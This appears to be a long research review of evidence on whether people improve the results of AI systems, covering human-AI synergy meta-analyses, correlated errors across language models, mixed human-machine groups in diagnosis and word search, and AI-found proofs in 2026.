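These losses are measured against the better of the two, which is sometimes the person, so they don't show how the combinations compare with the AI alone. The 2026 paper doesn't report an average for that comparison, but in the supplement to the 2024 paper, the combinations did better than the AI alone by an average of *g* = 0.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be anywhere from about zero to a medium-sized gain.

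This average combines two very different situations:

| Which did better alone? | Number of effects | Combination compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | +2.20 |
| All | 370 | +0.30 |

When the AI was stronger, adding a person moderately lowered performance. When the person was stronger, the combination unsurprisingly did far better than the AI alone, since the AI was doing badly. The overall average is positive mainly because people were still better in a third of the comparisons.

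That share will change as machines improve. If the effects in the two situations stayed the same, a simple average of them would turn negative once the AI was stronger in more than about 81% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because a better machine would also change the size of the effects, but it shows why an average from 2020 to 2023 is a poor guide to whether people help the much stronger machines of 2026. The −0.53 effect is more relevant to those machines.

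Even the average for one situation is a poor predictor of the result on a particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that over 97% of the variation in their 2024 results on synergy came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Among 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decisions, the combination did better than the AI alone in 165 and worse in 150.

### Can chance explain the loss?

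Comparing a human-machine combination with the higher of two averages, one for people alone and one for the machine alone, puts the combination at a disadvantage. Suppose all three would score 70% in the long run. An experiment uses a limited number of people and questions, so each measured average will be a little too high or too low. The higher of the first two is more likely to be too high, while the combination's average is about as likely to be too low as too high.

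If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of three points, the higher average will be about 71.7%. The combination then appears to lose 1.7 points, although it is just as good. If the participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, this apparent loss is a *g* of −0.11, about half the loss in the 2024 analysis and a third of that in the 2026 one.

That is the worst case, because the bias depends on the person and the machine being almost equally good. If the machine's true score is 10 points higher, its measured average will almost always be higher too, and the bias shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. Using the same questions for everyone can also reduce the bias, because questions that happen to suit the machine raise its score but also improve the advice it gives to people.

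The direct comparison with the AI alone avoids this problem because the baseline is always the same. Splitting the results by which side did better partly brings the problem back, since some machines will count as stronger only by chance. Chance could therefore exaggerate the −0.53, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

A combination can also look better than it is because the questions in a test happen to favor it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with AI advice had beaten both people alone and the AI alone on three tasks. They treated the questions as a random sample from a larger set and tested whether the advantage would hold for new questions. It held for the two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of a text, but not for the logical reasoning task.

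### Misplaced trust

In one experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own, little better than guessing, while an AI system was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time, which was 14 percentage points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at judging when the AI has spotted one. The same researchers used the same procedure to test bird identification, with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. These participants knew enough about birds to recognize many of the AI's mistakes.

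People who know a subject well can also give advice the wrong weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading of the scan, which is the same double counting that Amin and colleagues modeled.

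People can also make the opposite mistake of accepting too much of the machine's advice. In their seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which doctors correct fewer of the machine's errors when it is much better than they are.

Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of data from 1,621 participants shows how much people lose by misjudging when to trust an AI. Some participants received the AI's advice with an explanation but could not ask it questions. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

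Participants also differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was. The same tendency to defer can make someone look like a good partner for an accurate machine and a bad one for an inaccurate machine. A reviewer who does well with one system may therefore not do well with another.

### Can people learn when to trust a machine?

Most experiments give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Participants typically answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

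Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31), but when they got both, it did better (*g* = 0.30). An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but people who see the outcome can learn which explanations to trust.

The evidence for this is weak. The positive figure comes from only 24 effects, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Useful feedback is also easier to provide in an experiment than at work, where it may take years to learn the right answer.

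A formula can also set the weight given to human and machine judgements. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined human and machine predictions of the results of neuroscience studies, a task at which language models already beat people, according to how confident each side was. The combination could outperform either side alone, even where the AI was superior, according to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*. People may therefore waste useful information if they also have to decide how much weight their own opinion deserves.

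### Dividing the work

More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis had a person make the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If the person and the AI do different parts of the task instead, the person doesn't have to judge every answer. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labor did better, both against people alone and against whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The division itself may not be the cause, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

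Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance. They show how much the details matter.

- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and corrected it on particular features. The AI then used their corrections to make the assessment. Therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the combination 93%.
- In a task that involved classifying images, the AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right about each image, and gave the person only the images on which it expected to do worse. People alone were 67% accurate, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%.
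- An AI wrote summaries of online posts, and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone. But people who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8.

In the first two experiments, the machine was better than the people, but adding them still improved the result. The machine made the final assessment in one and decided who would answer in the other, so neither experiment relied on a person's general sense of when to trust it. In the third, the AI's draft seems to have held people back, but they still improved on what the AI wrote alone.

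### Asking people only when the machine is unsure

The image experiment suggests letting a stronger machine work alone when it is confident and asking a person when it isn't. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested versions of this rule on a much wider range of questions, covering science, logic puzzles, facts that people could look up, long texts, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 ordinary people recruited online took part, and three to five of them answered each question. The AI, a small model from 2025 called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

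On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, over the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small an effect, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

The gain could have been larger. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored almost 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, which made it hard to tell when to use the people's answers instead. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

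Xu and colleagues also examined 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. People working alone got 28.4% right, and the AI got 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. That put them ahead of the AI by about two answers out of 366.

Nearly all the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. They became about as accurate as the AI mostly by agreeing with it, which doesn't improve on what the AI could do alone.

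Dividing these questions into smaller ones didn't solve the problem. The AI split each question into about nine parts, sent the parts it was unsure of to people and then combined the answers. Overall accuracy was 26.3%, below that of people working alone. The method helped with long texts and facts but failed on every question about deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI might create subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was trying to deceive the user, so people would have no chance to judge that.

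The table compares the results that use accuracy. The last column shows how much the people added to the AI, in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Added by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Bird identification | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| Physical therapy assessments | 75% | 87% | 93% | +6 |
| Images assigned by the AI | 67% | 75% | 84% | +9 |
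| 952 varied questions, best rule | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | +0.4 |
| 122 questions on which the AI was unsure, with suggestions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +0.6 |

### Conversations with the machine

People added much more in the main experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analyzed. The 667 participants answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to put the pairs ahead of GPT-4o alone.

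Copying GPT-4o's answers could have improved people's results, but not beyond GPT-4o's own. People also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. A person might notice that an answer makes no sense, point out a condition the model has missed, or use a correct step from a failed solution. When people worked with GPT-4o, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

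Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points. The people who did best with AI were not always the best alone. People whose messages showed a better sense of what the AI knew and needed to be told got better answers from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

This is good evidence that a conversation can achieve more than one-way advice, but weaker evidence that the partner has to be a person, because the comparison was with a model working alone. A second model could also have checked the first one's answers, supplied a missing condition or prompted it to try again. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and later reasoning models do some of this checking themselves.

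### Rare errors, experts and networks

Average accuracy may not reflect the main reason for keeping people involved. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis argued that people supervise algorithms in medicine and other high-stakes work because of rare failures, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. The researchers agreed that preventing such errors could justify including people.

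A typical experiment could hardly detect this benefit. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a participant who sees 30 cases has only about a 3% chance of encountering one. People may also miss the errors they do encounter. The dominance trap suggests that they correct a machine less when it is much better than they are, and they have little reason to stay alert when it fails so rarely.

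Experts might do better than the ordinary participants in many of these studies. Xu and colleagues warn that their results could look very different with specialists, especially on advanced science questions. But in one test of deception, their participants' majority answer was right on 50 of 60 conversations, compared with 49 for the AI. The participants recognized attempts to manipulate a user, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A better rule for combining their answers could use that difference, even if neither the people nor the AI improved.

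Newer machines could change the results in either direction. They make fewer mistakes for people to correct, but they may also explain their answers better and be better at judging when to ask for help. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, which gave some reason for optimism. The −0.35 in the 2026 analysis doesn't continue that trend, although the studies were different. Because peer review takes time, even a new analysis consists mostly of experiments on models that people no longer use.

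Companies could run their own comparisons with current models and their own staff. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomized tests of people alone, AI alone and both together. She notes that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

Almost all of these experiments combine people with a single AI system. Xu and colleagues come closest to testing a group of machines, because their AI's answer was chosen by a vote among 20 attempts. People added almost nothing to that answer. But the attempts all came from one model, with no tools and no division of labor. In a network where other agents already search for errors, a person would have fewer mistakes left to find, and those would probably be harder to catch. A fair test would give the same checking job to a person in one group and an extra machine in the other.

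## Do mixed groups of people and machines beat groups of machines?

Mixed groups have beaten groups of machines at diagnosing written medical cases and at searching for a hidden word. The people helped because they made different mistakes from the machines or tried different ideas. But those machines are now out of date, and mixed groups have had a smaller advantage or none in tests on other tasks.

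### How many independent opinions does a group have?

Suppose several agents each estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure, and the group reports the average. If their errors are unrelated, the overestimates and underestimates will mostly cancel out. But if they all learned from the same misleading article, the average will contain the article's error no matter how many agents there are.

Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of *n* equally good agents is then as accurate as a group of

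*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

agents with unrelated errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this formula to research on voting from 1989 and 1992.

| Correlation of errors | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Limit for endless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

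If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 agents count as 3.26 independent ones, and more copies can raise that only to about 3.33. Adding a person can raise it further, even if she is much less accurate than an agent. Suppose her errors are unrelated to the agents' and have ten times the variance (average squared size) of an agent's. With the best possible weighting, an independent estimate counts in inverse proportion to its variance, so she counts as a tenth of an agent and raises the total to 3.36.

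This gain is small and easy to lose. The best weight for her estimate is about 3%. If she joined three agents and all four estimates were weighted equally, the group would fall from the equivalent of 1.9 independent agents to 1.1. The gain also requires her errors to be almost unrelated to the machines'. In the group of 100, she adds nothing if her errors have a correlation of about 0.18 with the error in the group's average, which could happen if she had read the same misleading article as the agents.

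The formula describes averages, but many groups have to choose one answer. If enough copies of a model vote, the answer the model gives most often wins. As copies are added, their accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right, and one more voter matters only when the vote is close. On open-ended questions, the right answer can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes are split among different answers. If a test or a proof checker can verify the right answer, only one member has to find it, so extra copies help as long as they keep trying new approaches.

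### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Groups of different language models, not just copies of one model, make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

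Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement two accurate models would have anyway. If the trend continues, machines will gain less from checking one another as they improve.

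Faulty tests could explain some of the mistakes that models appear to share. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake. As models make fewer real errors, these false ones make up a larger share of the errors recorded.

Recent measurements still show a lot of overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

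*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar gap with 15 models on a mixture of easier benchmarks. The best model scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and they closed almost none of this 4.4-point gap. One of them, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the best overall model for every question.

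A group that picks one of its members' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. Chen gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 330 math problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Such correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no pair's errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on none of the questions, an eighth of them or a quarter.

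Chen also estimated a correlation of 0.78 between the models' underlying tendencies to fail on the same math problems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' tendencies to fail are correlated, some errors remain no matter how many models are combined or how well. If each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, its formula gives a minimum error rate of about 6% at a correlation of 0.3 and 17% at 0.78. To know whether a person would help, researchers would have to test people on the questions that every machine gets wrong.

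Some good models do make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The deviations of one cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two models that deviated least, had a correlation of 0.12. Combining those two would give answers that are much more independent than combining two models from the cluster.

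Researchers disagree about how alike models are when a question has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' responses to 100 open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71% to 82%. The critique *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that two responses to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for convergence. The models' responses passed it two to three times as often, so they may still be unusually alike. But the critique found that changing the instructions, which the original study had considered inadequate, reliably made responses more varied.

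### Physicians and five language models

The best-known test of a mixed group against a group of machines is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals diagnose cases and then see the answer. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses, many of them ranked lists of possibilities. The researchers gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each for a ranked list of its five most probable diagnoses.

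The physicians and models did not discuss the cases. A program combined their lists in three steps:

1. It matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same answer.
2. It gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third place, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight based on accuracy in other cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.
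3. It added up the points and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

For example, suppose two models and a physician have equal weights. One model puts pneumonia first, the other puts heart failure first, and both put a blood clot in the lung second. The physician lists only the blood clot. The clot gets half a point from each model and one from the physician, for a total of two, while pneumonia and heart failure get one each, so the physician's answer wins. If both models had put pneumonia first, pneumonia and the clot would have tied at two points. Adding a third model with that same list would have put pneumonia ahead by 3 to 2.5.

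The group of five models did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding even one physician improved the results of the group and of any single model. Among single models, the gain was largest for the weakest and smallest for the strongest. Zöller and colleagues chart the margins over the machine-only group but don't state them in the text. Their figures on missed diagnoses do indicate how much a physician could contribute to a single model.

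Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, so in at least 10% of all cases a physician could supply a diagnosis that the model had missed. A group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. The models helped groups of physicians less, listing the right diagnosis in only 17% to 32% of the cases that a group of five missed.

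The models' answers matched each other more often than they matched the physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong. This supports the explanation that physicians helped by making different mistakes. But the mixed groups were also larger, because the researchers added physicians to the five models. Adding a sixth model might have helped too, though probably less, because its errors would have overlapped more with those of the other models.

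Real patients may benefit less than these cases suggest. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so they may have left out both very rare and very ordinary ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore consider the improvement an upper bound on what hospitals could expect. The best current models also miss fewer diagnoses than the models in the study, and the study's strongest model gained the least from adding a physician.

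### Newer tests on other tasks

In Xu and colleagues' tests, people could contribute less. They outscored the machine on only one of nine sets of questions, by 1.7 percentage points, while the machine led by 31.9 points on another. When people saw the machine's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, they scored only slightly higher than the machine alone.

The diagnosis study also made it easier to benefit from combining physicians and models, because each answer was a list of five diagnoses. A list that long has room for both a physician's suggestion and a model's, and it counts as correct if either is right. A group allowed only one answer has to discard one of the two suggestions when they differ.

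On a rating task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the machine was 87.7% accurate and people were 75.1% accurate. When the machine was least confident, the researchers replaced its answer with a majority vote of people. On those items, the machine was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so the combination did significantly better than the machine alone.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a group of two people and a machine on ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. One person and the machine first judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, the second person decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing one person the machine's advice. It didn't always beat the machine alone, but where people with advice had done worse than the machine,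 it reduced the gap.

This method is equivalent to a majority vote of two people and a machine. If their errors are independent, the group beats the machine when the square of each person's odds of being right is greater than the machine's odds. A machine that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so each person needs odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy. If the machine is right 99% of the time, each person must be right more than about 91% of the time. The same calculation applies if two weaker machines replace the people.

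The condition is harder to meet in practice because errors are not independent, and cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person correctly disagreed with the machine, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier analysis (Berger, 2026), also concluded that the method helps most when people and machines are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too closely correlated.

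A single machine can also beat both kinds of group. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked people and 20 language models to predict how new business ventures would do. Combining the predictions of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the combined predictions of the top three models, of all 20 models, and of all the people and models together. The people and models made their predictions separately, so the result might have been different if they had discussed them.

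*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions in which AI agents and simulated people worked on scientific data problems. Adding members could lower performance when nothing coordinated their work. Giving the group a shared memory and requiring a designated member to approve certain actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three. Because programs played the people, the experiment is better evidence about how to organize a group than about what real people know.

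### A word search with people and machines

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed groups with groups of machines in a guessing game. Players try to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess they see a score for how close the guess is in meaning to the hidden word. Each game has ten rounds. In each round, one player makes ten guesses and passes the best one on as a hint. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

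The table gives the average of the best scores in each round. An exact match would score about 202. The last column shows the share of words guessed in a game that were distinct.

| Players | Average best score | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 37% |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 58% |

The machines searched too narrowly. In games without people, Gemini's main strategy in 99% of rounds was to guess words close to the hint, even when the hint had a low score. People were more likely to try something different after a low-scoring hint. In mixed games, people's guesses led the machines to more promising groups of words, which the machines then searched efficiently. Gemini scored much higher in these games than in games without people.

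People scored about the same in mixed games as in games without machines. Mixed groups had a higher average than human-only groups because they found good guesses earlier, but the human-only groups caught up in rounds nine and ten. Adding machines to groups of people therefore sped up the search without improving the final result. Machine-only groups stopped improving after the fifth round and finished last, so adding people to them made a bigger difference.

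Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from June 2025, and newer models might search more widely, but GPT-5.1, released five months later, did no better on its own. Li and colleagues also tried making Gemini's guesses more random, showing it every earlier guess and letting players pass on written advice. None of these changes significantly improved its score.

Every game allowed 100 guesses, which is a fair way to compare strategies, but machines could make far more guesses for what it costs to pay one person. The machines in the experiment also only guessed words. The scores come from Word2Vec, a public collection of numbers that represent word meanings, so an agent that could run code could rule out every word that didn't fit the scores so far. It would probably find the answer within a few guesses, though most creative problems can't be solved this way.

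Li and colleagues describe a related experiment on creative writing by Shiiku and colleagues. Groups of machines began with better results than people, but their work became less varied over time. Mixed groups started lower and gradually improved. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.280 for creativity, while teams of three people scored 0.155. In teams of six, the machines' ideas were more novel, but the people's were more useful. This second study compared machines with people, so it doesn't show whether a mixed team would have done better than either.

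### Could different machines replace people?

The formula for independent opinions doesn't require any of them to come from a person. If a developer chose more varied models and reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.3 to 0.2, the limit would rise from 3.3 independent agents to 5. That gain of 1.7 is about 17 times the 0.1 gained from the inaccurate but independent person.

In the word game, replacing half of the Gemini players with GPT-5.1 raised the average score by about 8 points, while replacing about half with people raised it by about 23. Adding a second model therefore helped about a third as much as adding people. The two models together didn't use a wider variety of words than Gemini alone, so the improvement must have come from something that counting different words doesn't measure.

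Forecasters have had some success combining more than two models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine a fixed number of predictions about future events. Many leading models made such similar predictions that including more from the same or similar models helped little. The best groups combined accurate models that disagreed. Grok 4 was especially useful because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models.

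Chen likewise found that a varied group of models beat repeated attempts by one model when the members were equally good. When members are not equally good, the weaker ones can outvote the best one, as they did on Colombian law. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster can still add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. The survey also reports that discussion improved predictions in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones.

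Developers could also train models to differ, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their ten chess players. But difference alone is not enough, since making Gemini's guesses more random slightly increased the variety of its words without improving its results. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people and groups of machines, and similarly concludes that in both, members with different approaches can outperform members who are individually better but alike, but that too much difference makes it hard to work together.

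People are harder to replace where all the machines are weak. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%), while three people solved 96.1% on average. Even if every model had solved different problems, the six together could have solved at most 64%. On problems like these, a person would contribute much better answers as well as different ones. People will keep this advantage only until models learn to solve such problems.

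### Keeping people's opinions independent

People's judgments may become less independent of AI as they use it more. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual stories better but more alike. If a physician consulted one model in a group before checking the group's answers, her opinion might repeat that model's mistake.

AI help can also make people's mistakes more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and their majority votes 70.5% of the time. The votes would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been independent, so people have correlated errors too. A measure of how many errors they shared fell from 47.1 to 25.7 when they had AI help during the task. But this measure compares people only with one another, so it doesn't show whether their remaining errors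 had become more like the machine's.

Berger and colleagues' method keeps people's judgments independent of the machine's by asking them to judge a case before they see its answer. This takes more human work than ordinary advice, because a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The second person could be a senior specialist, who would see only the disputed cases.

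People may also behave differently when they know other members of the group are machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment with a game in which two players do better over many rounds by cooperating, but can gain in the short run by cheating. Programs were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners learned they were playing with a program. Li and colleagues didn't tell their participants that some of the hints came from AI. In a workplace where everyone knew, people might ignore a machine's good hints, or follow them so closely that they stopped exploring on their own.

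## What have machines working without people achieved so far?

Agents have proved long-standing conjectures and written large programs with little or no human help while they worked. They do worse on work that no program can check. In November 2026, the best agent still fell short of a professional more than half the time on paid freelance projects. People using the same agents have attempted hardly any of the same tasks, so these results are good evidence of what machines can do alone but weak evidence that adding people would have made the results worse.

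### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which an algorithm must determine whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves three switches. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try. Better algorithms multiply the work by less than two for each extra switch, but under the hypothesis, no algorithm could bring that factor arbitrarily close to one.

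The new algorithm takes at most about

2^(*c* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *c* is a constant. The fraction shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the average factor per switch gets closer and closer to one. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.46 for 10^100 of them. The algorithm therefore matters for theory, not for practical software.

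*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports in its statement of contributions that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". One copy writing at Claude Opus 5's normal speed would take about three days to produce that much text. At an assumed $100 per million tokens, the text would cost $1,400, not counting the model's training or any failed attempts. The statement doesn't identify who gave the model the problem.

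Claude found its algorithm without human help, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to improve the presentation. An OpenAI model found a similar algorithm on the same day, also without help. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), which cites reporting in Science, OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

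### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computers. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

The probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

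*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so the influence of *x*₄ is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so the influence of *x*₁ is 0.02. The conjecture is that every such polynomial, however many bits it has, has a bit with substantial influence unless the polynomial's value hardly varies.

An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats. Once no remaining bit has much influence, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. The proof shows that this takes few enough readings to rule out an exponential quantum advantage on most random strings.

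PSI's system ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day it had a complete proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted. The company then gave the system related problems, and while working on them the system improved the result twice. 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness.

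Four Stanford researchers, who had settled a special case in August, also read the proof, sent PSI comments and began a shorter explanation for experts. Although no people took part in the search, the proof builds on earlier ideas by mathematicians such as Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed beyond the model itself. The proof may therefore be stronger evidence about the model than about the way its copies worked together. Aaronson was also surprised that OpenAI hadn't included the conjecture in a large release of results a few weeks earlier, since he assumed the company had tried it. Companies seldom publish the problems their machines fail to solve, so a list of proofs doesn't show how often machine-only work succeeds.

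### One system with and without a mathematician

Google's Cogentic has produced results both with and without a mathematician's guidance. It is a group of agents running on Gemini 4, and 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how they work:

1. An orchestrator splits a problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents try to prove the result along each one.
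2. Some reviewers examine each draft alone. Others compare all the drafts from the same round, looking for blind spots that the agents share. Both treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until they have evidence otherwise.
3. If a draft fails but contains a correct intermediate result, the reviewers check that result again and add it to a permanent record. The record also lists dead ends.

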